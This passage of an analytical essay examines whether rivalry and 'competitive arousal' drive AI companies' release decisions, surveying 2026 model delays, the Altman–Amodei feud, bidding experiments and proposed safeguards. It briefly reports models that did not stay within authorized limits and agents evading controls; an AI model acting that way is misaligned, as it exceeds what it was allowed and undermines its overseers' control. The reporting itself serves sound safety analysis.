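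OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company letting test results override its release schedule. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic at the time, which had released Opus 5.5 six days before the report.

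Meta also delayed a model that September. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He had a reason to emphasize the delay, because it supported his argument that companies can hold back a model when necessary without a general agreement.

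Anthropic's delays go back to the first version of Claude. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) quotes him but is otherwise skeptical of Anthropic's claims about slowing down.

In the most recent delay, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to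 copy it. He says that no incident caused the delay.

| Company | What it held back | Length | Stated reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First version of Claude, 2022 | About a year | Safety research | Company statement |
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June 2026 | Amodei calls it a sacrifice of part of Anthropic's lead | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced in August 2026 | Strengthening controls after the Hugging Face attack | Company statement |
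| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models with tools | From September 2026, until it had more safeguards | Agents evading controls | Company statement |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September 2026 | Failures in internal tests | Newspaper report |
| Meta | A Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security | Company statement |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | Security and alignment | Company statement and securities filing |

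Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would halve its lead. This assumes the finished model also comes out six weeks later. If Anthropic used the time to prepare better data or correct problems that would have come up during training, it could make up part of the delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) opens by describing a delayed release, but Anthropic postponed the start of training.

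Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. A company could also describe a delay it would have had anyway, for example because chips arrived late, as a safety measure. The best evidence against this is Anthropic's listing document of October 26, which Tech Trenches also describes. It disclosed that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. Anthropic told investors this a month before Amodei publicly presented the delay as responsible leadership, and it could face legal trouble if the claim were false.

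The filing doesn't prove how long the delay was or how much it cost. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept releasing products during the same period, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Both companies slowed work on future models but kept competing through the models they had already built.

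### Public support for slowing down

The leaders' public statements have been less consistent than the list of delays. After Amodei's September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). On October 5, he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some risks. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, describes this as pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development.

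By November, Altman was calling for caution again. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company really knew what the other was doing, and that "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad. He said this the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when doubts about its safety could have hurt the price. Still, the launch of ChatGPT supports his point about secrecy, because OpenAI hurried it out in response to a rumor.

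On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for legislation on the pace of AI development but described stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Both companies supported some kind of restraint, although a company gives up much less by stating its support than by delaying a model.

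Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also committed Anthropic to a new 14-day wait between finishing a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Each day of a required wait would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, because its American competitors would have to wait too.

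Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the listing document a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are small exceptions to that. Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining before the essay appeared, so competitors' public support in November for slowing down can't have caused the decision. Since the new training run was not due to start until January 2027, nobody could yet tell whether the delay would move the release of the finished model.

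## Whether AI company leaders decide under competitive arousal

When Altman told employees in November 2022 to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, he may have calmly worked out what being first was worth. He may also have been in the state that leads bidders to exceed their limits. The claim that AI leaders race in that state has four premises:

1. Release races confront leaders with a named rival, a deadline and an audience.
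2. These conditions arouse experienced executives as they arouse participants in experiments.
3. The arousal changes what the leaders decide.
4. The changed decision carries more risk than the leaders would accept outside the contest with the same information and payoffs.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each is 70 percent likely given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is about 24 percent (0.7⁴).

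### A named rival, a deadline and an audience

Most of the conditions that predicted rivalry between college basketball teams also apply to Altman and Amodei. Their companies are both in San Francisco, have similar standing, and keep competing for the same customers, researchers and investors. Neither company has kept a lasting lead. Angelopoulos of Arena calls the contest "all-out war between these guys" in the Reuters article in The Indian Express. Executives at both companies pressed their stock-listing advisers for information about the other company's plans. Some banks that worked for both companies put up barriers between their teams to prevent leaks.

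The two men also used to work together at OpenAI. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, based on interviews with employees and people close to the leaders, describes years of quarrels over power and credit. Amodei joined in 2016 and came to feel that Altman underplayed his contributions. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. When Amodei asked for a promotion the next year, Altman agreed and told the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as two of the company's founders. A few months later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting against him, and they shouted at him. The siblings left OpenAI at the end of 2020.

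The conflict continued after they left. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in late 2023, directors briefly spoke with Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. Altman returned within days, but Reuters reports that the merger idea infuriated many OpenAI employees and that their anger lasted.

The quarrel reached a mass audience in February 2026, when Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. In one, described in The Indian Express, a man in a park asks how to get visible stomach muscles and receives robotic advice that turns into a sales pitch for insoles. According to Fortune (2026), Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, saw it as the start of a "trash talk era" in AI. Later that month, at a summit in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi encouraged the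 executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, refused.

Public hostility may be marketing. To Vima reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. Mint's *How the OpenAI-Anthropic feud could warp the future of AI* interprets Amodei's veiled criticism of OpenAI in early 2026 as an attempt to set Anthropic apart before both companies listed their shares. A Super Bowl advertisement is also poor evidence of anyone's emotions, because it takes a long time to write and film.

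But marketing can't explain the fights before 2021, when Amodei had no company to promote. It is also a weaker explanation for what he wrote to his staff in 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. He called OpenAI "mendacious" and said the facts fitted a pattern he had often seen in Altman. The *Journal*'s sources may have taken sides, and Amodei may have meant his message to rally employees. Still, the rivalry was probably real before either company could benefit from it.

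The effect of this history on their competition is harder to judge. Ice hockey players competed harder against former teams but more gently against former teammates, perhaps because they still liked them. Altman and Amodei show little sign of such fondness for each other. But Fortune reports that their companies have tested the safety of each other's models before release, so the rivalry hasn't prevented all cooperation.

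The deadline resembles the auction experiments less closely. Müller's fast clock raised the price every half-second, and bidders couldn't stop it. A company that hears a rumor usually doesn't know when its competitor will launch, so its leader has to set his own deadline and can later move it. The uncertainty may increase the pressure, since any day could be too late, but it also lets him wait.

AI leaders have an audience that includes their own employees. Reuters reports that in April 2026, partly to reassure employees demoralized by Anthropic's growth, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's financial figures were inflated. A leader in that position may want a quick victory to show employees. But researchers have barely tested how spectators affect bidding, so a large audience is weaker evidence of competitive arousal than a known rival is.

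### Arousal in experienced executives

No published study appears to have measured an AI chief executive's heart rate, skin conductance or stress hormones during a release decision. The available evidence is what leaders and their colleagues have said, some of it under oath.

The most emotional statements come from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it. In February 2016, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was far ahead of OpenAI, Musk wrote to Brockman that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", in an email quoted by The Decoder. In another email that year, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, he compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play with toys, and concluded that OpenAI had to "step up our game dramatically". According to Digitpatrox, Brockman testified in 2026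 that Musk had been "very consistent and fixated" on DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

Musk also wanted to hurry, according to testimony by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, about a staff meeting in February 2018 (The American Bazaar, 2026). Musk seemed determined to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, because he feared that another company would develop it first and might misuse it. Achiam objected to the rushed timeline.

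This is good evidence that a rival can preoccupy an AI leader for years, but weaker evidence of competitive arousal. In his 2016 email, Musk gave a reason for his stress other than wanting to win, namely that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Someone who believed that could want OpenAI to hurry even while calm. OpenAI also had no commercial product to release at the time, and Brockman and Achiam both worked for the company Musk was suing.

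Altman has come closer to connecting a feeling with a faster release. In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases" (quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). If he meant it, his reaction resembles the challenge pattern that Hangen and colleagues found in competitors who took more risks. But he was writing in public while DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's download chart, so he had good reason to sound eager. He also didn't say he was bringing the releases forward because he felt invigorated.

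Altman sounded much calmer in December 2025, after OpenAI responded to Google's Gemini 3 model by declaring a "code red", an all-out effort to improve its products. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Kantrowitz quotes him calling code reds "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do". People at OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the office was focused but not panicked.

These descriptions don't rule out arousal. A chief executive wants to appear in control, and may not feel calm even in a calm office. Even an honest leader might be wrong about what affected a decision, since the participants who bid on jars of coins after seeing pictures of sharks didn't notice any influence on their bids.

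Leaders may react less to a code red once they have been through several. Altman said he expected one "once maybe twice a year", according to Windows Central. Heart rates in Müller's experiment fell over only 15 auctions, although he attributed this to sitting still. But an auction for a few euros is easier to get used to than a contest with an old enemy for hundreds of billions of dollars.

News about competitors probably arouses AI company leaders at least sometimes, but no one knows how strongly, or whether they are still aroused when they make decisions. A leader who wears a fitness watch could help researchers find out by sharing its recordings, along with the times when he learned of competitors' plans and made his own decisions.

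### From a moment of excitement to a release

An auction bid takes seconds, while an AI release takes weeks or months and involves many people. To and colleagues expect rivalry to affect risk-taking less when people decide over a longer period. Altman told the same interviewer that code reds had historically lasted six to eight weeks, which is far longer than a person's heart rate stays raised.

Renewed arousal could directly explain only a few of a leader's decisions, even if the rivalry lasts and each announcement by the competitor excites him again. Suppose he hears ten exciting pieces of news during an eight-week code red, and each keeps him aroused for an hour. If he works 50 hours a week, he is aroused for 10 of 400 working hours, or 2.5 percent of the time.

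The few decisions that leaders make quickly might matter most. It takes a minute to tell employees to launch a product as soon as possible, but once they have dropped other work and informed partners, reversing the order is expensive and embarrassing. A leader could therefore start a hurried release while excited and leave calm people to carry it out. But he can also reconsider on any later day. If the order still seems right to him after a night's sleep, a lasting desire to win or a real advantage explains it better than arousal does.

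Colleagues may object too, but a chief executive can overrule them. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's finance chief to find a way when she doubted that the company could be ready for a stock listing on his schedule. ChatGPT seems to have been launched with little oversight. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, the former board member Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. Her complaint was about how OpenAI's leaders treated the board, and it doesn't show that the board considered ChatGPT dangerous.

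Involving more people in a decision doesn't necessarily make it more cautious, because employees may urge their leader on if they are still angry about the proposed merger with Anthropic. Calm engineers and lawyers would restrain a provoked executive better than people who share his rivalry.

Competition can speed up a release without making it riskier. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told Fortune that a December 2025 update wasn't a response to Gemini 3, but that the extra resources from the code red had helped bring it out sooner. A company that moves 50 more people onto a project can finish earlier without dropping any tests. The risk increases only if the haste reduces testing or leaves less time to act on the results.

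#### An experimental AI race

People respond to each other's risky moves when they race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more right away, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each additional round.

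Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. Contrary to another prediction, participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the researchers found that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

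The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. The same estimates imply that a lead slightly increased the odds of choosing Unsafe again when the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe.

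The stronger finding, about the opponent's last move, fits the idea that each announcement by a rival renews the pressure. But the results include no measure of arousal. A calm player who sees the opponent choose Unsafe can also expect the opponent to choose it again and decide that playing Safe will lose the race. An AI company leader who quickly answers a competitor's release may be reasoning the same way.

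### The leaders' own standard

AI leaders say that competition makes them move faster than they would like. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

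A leader who says he would wait three months if everyone else did, but won't wait alone, isn't necessarily taking excessive risks by his own standard, because the two situations have different payoffs. His company could lose its customers if it waited alone, but not if all the companies waited together, so he can dislike the race and still respond to it calmly.

Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, reports that Anthropic changed its safety policy in 2026, pulling back from a pledge to halt or withhold models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures. The company gave competitive pressure and a lack of faith in one-sided pledges as its reasons. Competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise. But the company wrote the change into a policy and published its reasons, which looks much more like a response to incentives than like a bid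 in the last seconds of an auction.

#### ChatGPT as a test case

The launch of ChatGPT is a better test because OpenAI's leaders had considered releasing it in March 2023 before they heard about Anthropic's chatbot. Their decision to launch earlier resembles a bidder's decision to exceed a set limit when an opponent appears.

But the rumor also changed what OpenAI knew. Anthropic's researchers understood the technology as well as anyone, so their work on a chatbot suggested that such a product was feasible and worth building. A dealer who raises her limit after seeing two specialists bid is reasoning the same way. The rumor also made it more likely that OpenAI would lose the advantage of being first if it waited. The plan for March was based on different information and payoffs, so it is the wrong comparison for judging whether competitive arousal affected the decision.

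A fairer comparison replaces Anthropic with an impersonal threat. Suppose OpenAI had learned in mid-November that a new law might soon close the market to new chatbots, and that waiting until March was as likely to hurt it, and by as much, as letting Anthropic launch first. The rivalry added risk if Altman would then have taken until January to test the product, but not if he would still have told employees to hurry. Only Altman could say which he would have done, and after nearly four years he might be honestly mistaken.

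ChatGPT's enormous success doesn't settle the question, because reckless decisions often turn out well. Suppose a carefully considered early launch would succeed 95 percent of the time and a reckless one 80 percent of the time. Someone who initially thinks the two equally likely, and then learns that the launch succeeded, should raise the probability that it was carefully considered only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent.

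A successful launch would be stronger evidence that leaders decided carefully if reckless launches usually failed. But a company can skip a test, launch successfully, and never find out what the test would have shown.

Commercial success also doesn't reflect harms that the leaders themselves care about. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) notes that ChatGPT led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to declare his own code red three years earlier. The launch thus helped speed up the race that OpenAI's chief scientist now worries about. If Altman expected this in 2022 and gave it little weight because he wanted to beat Anthropic, he may have taken an excessive risk even though his company profited. If he didn't foresee it, he made a forecasting mistake, which can happen without competitive arousal.

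OpenAI's leaders may instead have been too slow before the rumor because they underestimated demand for a chatbot. In that case, rivalry pushed them toward a better commercial decision, as it may do for football coaches who are usually too cautious. Reuters doesn't report that Altman or anyone else involved came to regret the launch.

The case is therefore weak evidence that the leaders made a worse decision by their own standard, though news of a named competitor probably hastened the decision.

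### Other explanations of the AI race

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies racing to develop AGI trade speed against safety. Competition can push them toward speed because of what they stand to gain or lose. Such a model shows that incentives may be enough to cause a dangerous race, even without psychological causes such as competitive arousal, but not whether incentives account for all of the haste in a particular release.

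The same reasoning suggests that leaders' personalities probably don't explain the race as a whole. If Altman and Amodei retired tomorrow, their successors would face the same investors and competitors, and the race would continue. The argument is weaker for the timing of a single launch, which could depend on whether the person in charge gives an order tonight or asks for a week to think.

Henning Piezunka, a management researcher at the Wharton School, is one of the few scholars to have applied the psychology of rivalry to AI companies. In a discussion for Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, he draws on research from business and sports to consider how healthy rivalry in AI can turn destructive and what goes on in executives' minds when they make decisions. Applying these findings to AI is reasonable, but they still need to be tested on the people who make release decisions.

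*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different psychological explanation. It notes that inventors have often harmed themselves by being reckless or by convincing themselves that something dangerous was safe, and that many AI executives openly acknowledge the danger and talk about reconciling themselves to it. People can hold such attitudes for years, so this explanation fits long projects better than competitive arousal does. It also predicts that a leader would keep taking the same risks on a day with no news about competitors.

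Few people seem to have argued directly against the competitive arousal explanation of AI releases, perhaps because few have proposed it. The analyst Gil Luria comes closest in Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* (2026), defending competition as the reason American society has done so well for almost 250 years. He could be right about the benefits of competition even if competitive arousal sometimes impairs executives' judgment.

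### Tests that would separate arousal from incentive

If personal rivalry makes leaders hurry, they should speed up more against a rival than against another competitor who threatens them equally. OpenAI has reacted quickly to at least three competitors: Anthropic in 2022, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Google in December 2025. DeepSeek is the most useful comparison because it was a new competitor with which Altman had no long personal history. Within about a week of its launch, he promised earlier releases. This counts against a special role for his rivalry with Amodei, though a new opponent could also cause competitive arousal.

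A proper comparison would need a measure of how threatening each competitor seemed at the time. Altman later indicated that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than OpenAI had expected, so the actual loss of users would be a misleading measure of that threat. Researchers would have to compare the company's forecasts from the days before it decided with how far it moved its release dates.

One company would provide too few cases to test whether leaders react faster to personal rivals. Suppose OpenAI declared eight code reds in five years, four against its leaders' personal rivals and four against other competitors. Even if all four reactions to rivals were faster than the other four, that would happen by chance one time in 70. Any overlap between the groups would weaken the evidence further. Researchers would have to combine records from several companies. They would also have to check that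 the leaders' rivals weren't just the most dangerous competitors.

Haste that brings no advantage would be stronger evidence of competitive arousal. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a possible but ambiguous example. Murgia reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents to claim a solution to a famous problem about the equations in September 2026, while a mathematician and his collaborator at Anthropic were already close. If the solution was coming anyway, OpenAI paid millions to find it first. But being first brings scientific credit and publicity, which are worth money to a company that wants to sell shares. A clearer case would be a team that rushed to finish before a rival even though nobody outside the company would ever learn who had been first.

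Insults could also help researchers distinguish competitive arousal from a response to incentives. A competitor's new model changes what a company can gain by waiting, but a refusal to join hands on a stage doesn't. If companies brought releases forward after personal snubs as well as after commercial threats, incentives would explain the pattern poorly. Researchers would have to exclude insults that lose a company customers, as a successful advertisement mocking it might.

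Written release criteria would help researchers judge whether a decision was worse by the leader's own standard. Before hearing about a competitor's plans, the company would record which tests a model had to pass and how long testing should take. Researchers could then count the requirements it dropped after the news and ask the leaders months later whether they would drop them again. They should ask about both successful and unsuccessful launches, since people rarely regret risks that turned out well. Regret would still not prove arousal, because leaders can also regret a calm decision based on a bad forecast. The evidence would be stronger if leaders regretted dropping requirements after news about rivals more often than they regretted dropping them under other deadlines.

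Internal records from just before and just after a rival's announcement could provide the most direct evidence. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made private emails from 2016 public, so such records can come out, if only years later. If incentives drove a decision, the records should show that someone raised the estimate of how much a delay would hurt the company before the leader changed the date. If arousal drove it, the leader might order the change within minutes of the news and give reasons afterwards. A fast order isn't enough by itself to show arousal, since a well-prepared company may have decided in advance how to react. The next few days would help distinguish the two, because an order that came mainly from excitement should start to look doubtful once the excitement passes, especially if nobody has announced the date yet. An order based on a real advantage should look just as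 sensible a week later.

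## What reduces competitive escalation

An order that a leader gives in excitement may look doubtful only after the contest is over. Hafenbrädl and Woike (2018), in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, compared several precautions and found that the obvious one, deciding beforehand how far to go and then sticking to it, did little good.

### Limits, practice and other people's losses

One set of experiments used a dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay. Swiss students bid for 10 Swiss francs in a laboratory, in groups of four and without spectators. Everyone first had to pass a test on the rules, and a timer restarted after every bid. In six of the seven groups that had no preparation, somebody bid more than 10 francs, and the winners lost an average of 4.64 francs. Among executives with at least seven years of professional experience, four of seven groups went over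 10 francs, and bids were about as high as the students'.

Another 28 students each set a limit before the auction. If a student went over it, the computer highlighted the limit in red and displayed a warning but still accepted the bid. Although 24 of them set limits of 10 francs or less, 11 of the 28 exceeded their limits, and bidding in one group reached 111 francs. A further 28 students saw a table of what the first seven groups had bid and lost, and had to answer questions about it. Only one of their groups went over 10 francs.

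Hafenbrädl and Woike repeated the comparison online with 1,001 Americans, who bid for 50 cents against a computer program that kept bidding until the price reached 110 cents. Participants knew that they were bidding against a program and that it imitated earlier players.

| Preparation | Laboratory groups that went over 10 francs | Online participants who bid over 50 cents | Average highest bid online |
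|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 7 | 26% | 42 cents |
| Setting a limit | 5 of 7 | 28% | 43 cents |
| Seeing earlier players' results | 1 of 7 | 18% | 34 cents |
| Playing an ordinary auction | 5 of 7 | 47% | 54 cents |
| Playing a dollar auction | 1 of 7 | Tested with a different game | |

The online figures are more reliable because the groups were much larger and people were randomly assigned to each type of preparation. In the laboratory, the students who set limits or saw earlier results were in a different experiment from those who had no preparation. Online, seeing other people's results still helped, but only by about 8 cents. Setting a limit made no detectable difference, and the data make a benefit of 5 cents or more unlikely. Of those who set a limit, 61 percent exceeded it.

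Direct experience also reduced escalation. Executives who played a second dollar auction cut their average loss from 5.07 to 1.18 francs, although three of their seven groups still went over 10 francs. Online, the second game was a variant in which both players' costs rose by 5 cents every five seconds until one quit. Participants who had just played a dollar auction stayed in until costs reached 44 cents on average, compared with 61 cents for those who had not.

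Experience doesn't reliably prevent escalation, however. The class that bid $2,000 for a $20 bill had already seen another sell for $54. Hafenbrädl and Woike add that the bidders did not have to pay the full $2,000 and may have guessed this while bidding, which makes the auction weaker evidence of lost control.

IESE Insight's *How Not to Lose Your Head in a Bidding War*, a summary from Hafenbrädl's business school, recommends seeking advice from people who have been through such a contest. That may be sensible, but the experiments didn't test it. Participants got no advice, only figures showing how many earlier players had lost money.

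#### Why people exceed their own limits

Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the broken limits to a "hot-cold empathy gap". A calm person can't fully imagine how much she will want to win once the bidding starts, so she sets a limit that no longer seems relevant when she reaches it. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Woike says most people overestimate their self-control and should practice handling such situations in training seminars.

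Participants' comments fit this explanation. One wrote of the computer program, "I wanted to inflict financial damage to it". People who bid more also reported stronger positive feelings, such as excitement and determination. But they reported these feelings after the auction, and Hafenbrädl and Woike took no physiological measurements.

The rules of the dollar auction can also lead a calm person to exceed a limit, because one more small bid can be worthwhile even if the opponent is unlikely to give up. In an ordinary auction, a losing bidder pays nothing and has no such reason to continue. Limits may therefore fail less often in ordinary auctions than in these experiments, although some bidders in the Chicago cow sales exceeded theirs.

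Beliefs about the opponent could also explain the other results. Participants who first played an ordinary auction escalated most if their opponent in it had stopped at 46 cents, perhaps because they expected the next opponent to stop early too. The table of earlier losses showed that opponents rarely give up in time, so it could have worked by correcting a misjudgment that participants had made while calm.

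On either explanation, a limit is weak if bidders can lift it themselves, because they have to enforce it just when they want to keep bidding. Hafenbrädl and Woike compare this problem to that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not free himself when he heard the Sirens. Hafenbrädl and Woike did not test a limit that someone else enforces. Such a limit would stop the bidding by definition, but it is unclear whether people would accept one and set it sensibly.

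### Weakening the triggers

Malhotra and colleagues advise managers to learn to recognize rivalry, time pressure and the presence of an audience, and then to take preventive action, such as reducing the time pressure. But according to a reader's notes on their article, *Don't Win a Pyrrhic Victory* (2008), they accept that people enjoy winning and that beating a competitor can bring strategic benefits.

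Knowing about the problem seems to help only a little. Hafenbrädl and Woike cite an experiment by Graf and colleagues in which 31 percent of untrained participants chose to sacrifice profit to do better than a competitor. The most effective of five kinds of training, which included reading quotations from Malhotra and colleagues' article, reduced this to 23 percent, but the evidence for the reduction was weak. In one of Hafenbrädl and Woike's smaller online experiments, some participants first imagined an opponent bidding the full 50 cents and decided what they would do. Their highest bids were about 5 cents lower than those of other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

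Changing the situation has better evidence behind it. In Müller's ascending auctions, a fast clock raised bids only when bidders faced human opponents, and the competitive emails in Malhotra's field experiment worked only when rivalry and time pressure coincided. If escalation requires both rivalry and time pressure, a company has to remove only one of them, and it can remove a deadline more easily than a competitor. The advice about audiences remains almost untested.

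Müller also came closest to testing a delay. A wait of at least 25 seconds between price steps lowered prices only slightly, but 25 seconds may be too short for anyone to calm down. An experiment with a break of an hour or a night would be more informative for companies.

Research on managing the emotion is less direct. Hafenbrädl and Woike cite work by Ku in which people who regretted escalating were less likely to escalate again immediately afterwards. They also mention that negotiators may do better if they see their arousal as positive. They suspect the opposite holds in a bidding war, where treating a racing heart as a warning could give people a reason to stop, but they didn't test this.

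### Measures for a release decision

Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on the release of an AI model. The experiments suggest which ones are worth trying, but a company also has to consider what it would lose if being first is a real advantage.

#### A date set without reference to a competitor

A company could schedule its release for a set time after training ends, whatever it hears about competitors. Rivalry would then be less likely to trigger escalation. But a fixed date is also a deadline, and employees may leave work undone to meet it. The rule is safer if it sets only the earliest release date, so that the company can still launch later.

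A company bound to a launch date gives up whatever it would have gained by launching earlier. If OpenAI had been bound to a date in March 2023, it could have lost much of the advantage that ChatGPT gave it. The easiest way around the rule is to choose the date after hearing a rumor and give another reason for it. That would be harder if the company had to give its board the date before training ended.

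#### Testing time that a rival's announcement cannot shorten

A minimum testing period removes much of the time pressure. The leader may still badly want to win, but can't cut testing to do so. Anthropic has a rule of this kind, which requires a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, although the rule concerns use inside the company.

Suppose the remaining tests take four weeks, there is a 50 percent chance that a competitor launches in that time, and coming second would cost $200 million. Waiting then has an expected cost of $100 million. If the tests would prevent a failure that costs the company $3 billion, waiting saves the company money on average when the chance of such a failure is above about 3.3 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, waiting would cost the company a net $70 million on average, though it might still protect the public from harm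 that the company doesn't pay for.

The example also suggests that changes in a leader's risk estimates can help detect competitive arousal. If a leader puts the chance of failure at 5 percent before the competitor's announcement and at 2 percent an hour later, the decision changes from waiting to launching, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. A company could ask leaders to write down their estimates before testing begins.

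A company can evade a minimum testing period by starting the clock before the model is finished, calling an early launch a "preview", or doing less testing within the period. The number of days is also a crude measure of testing, because automated tests may do in an afternoon what once took a week. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes building more of these tests to keep up with the company's more frequent model improvements. A better rule would list the tests and require time to fix any problems found.

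#### A decision-maker outside the contest

Someone who doesn't compete with the rival could make the final decision. This removes the leader's personal rivalry from that decision, although the people who prepare it may still feel rivalry themselves. But an outsider may know less about the market and take longer, which matters most when being first is an advantage. An outsider can also be wrong, like the advisers and analysts who approved of Boston Scientific's bid for Guidant.

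Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough. They can approve or reject recommendations about deployment, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If the committee made the final decision instead, the people deciding would be further from the competition. Executives could still influence the outcome by choosing what the committee sees or by telling it that a delay would be disastrous, so the committee would need direct access to the testers.

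#### No public date before the tests end

A company that waits until testing is complete to announce a release date avoids creating a deadline for itself, which is the main argument for waiting. Waiting also weakens the audience's influence, because customers and journalists can't hold the company to a date it hasn't announced.

The rule does little harm in a race that outsiders can't see, but more when customers are about to sign with a competitor and would wait if they knew a better model was coming. Leaders can evade it with hints and private promises to large customers. After DeepSeek's launch, Altman created a public expectation of speed by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", even though he gave no date.

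Of the four measures, protected testing time has the most support from the experiments and is the easiest for an outsider to check. Any of them puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors follow the same rule. Altman and Brockman made this argument in their November essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind, and that OpenAI says its own pause in 2026 hurt its competitive position.

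### Company rules that mention competitors

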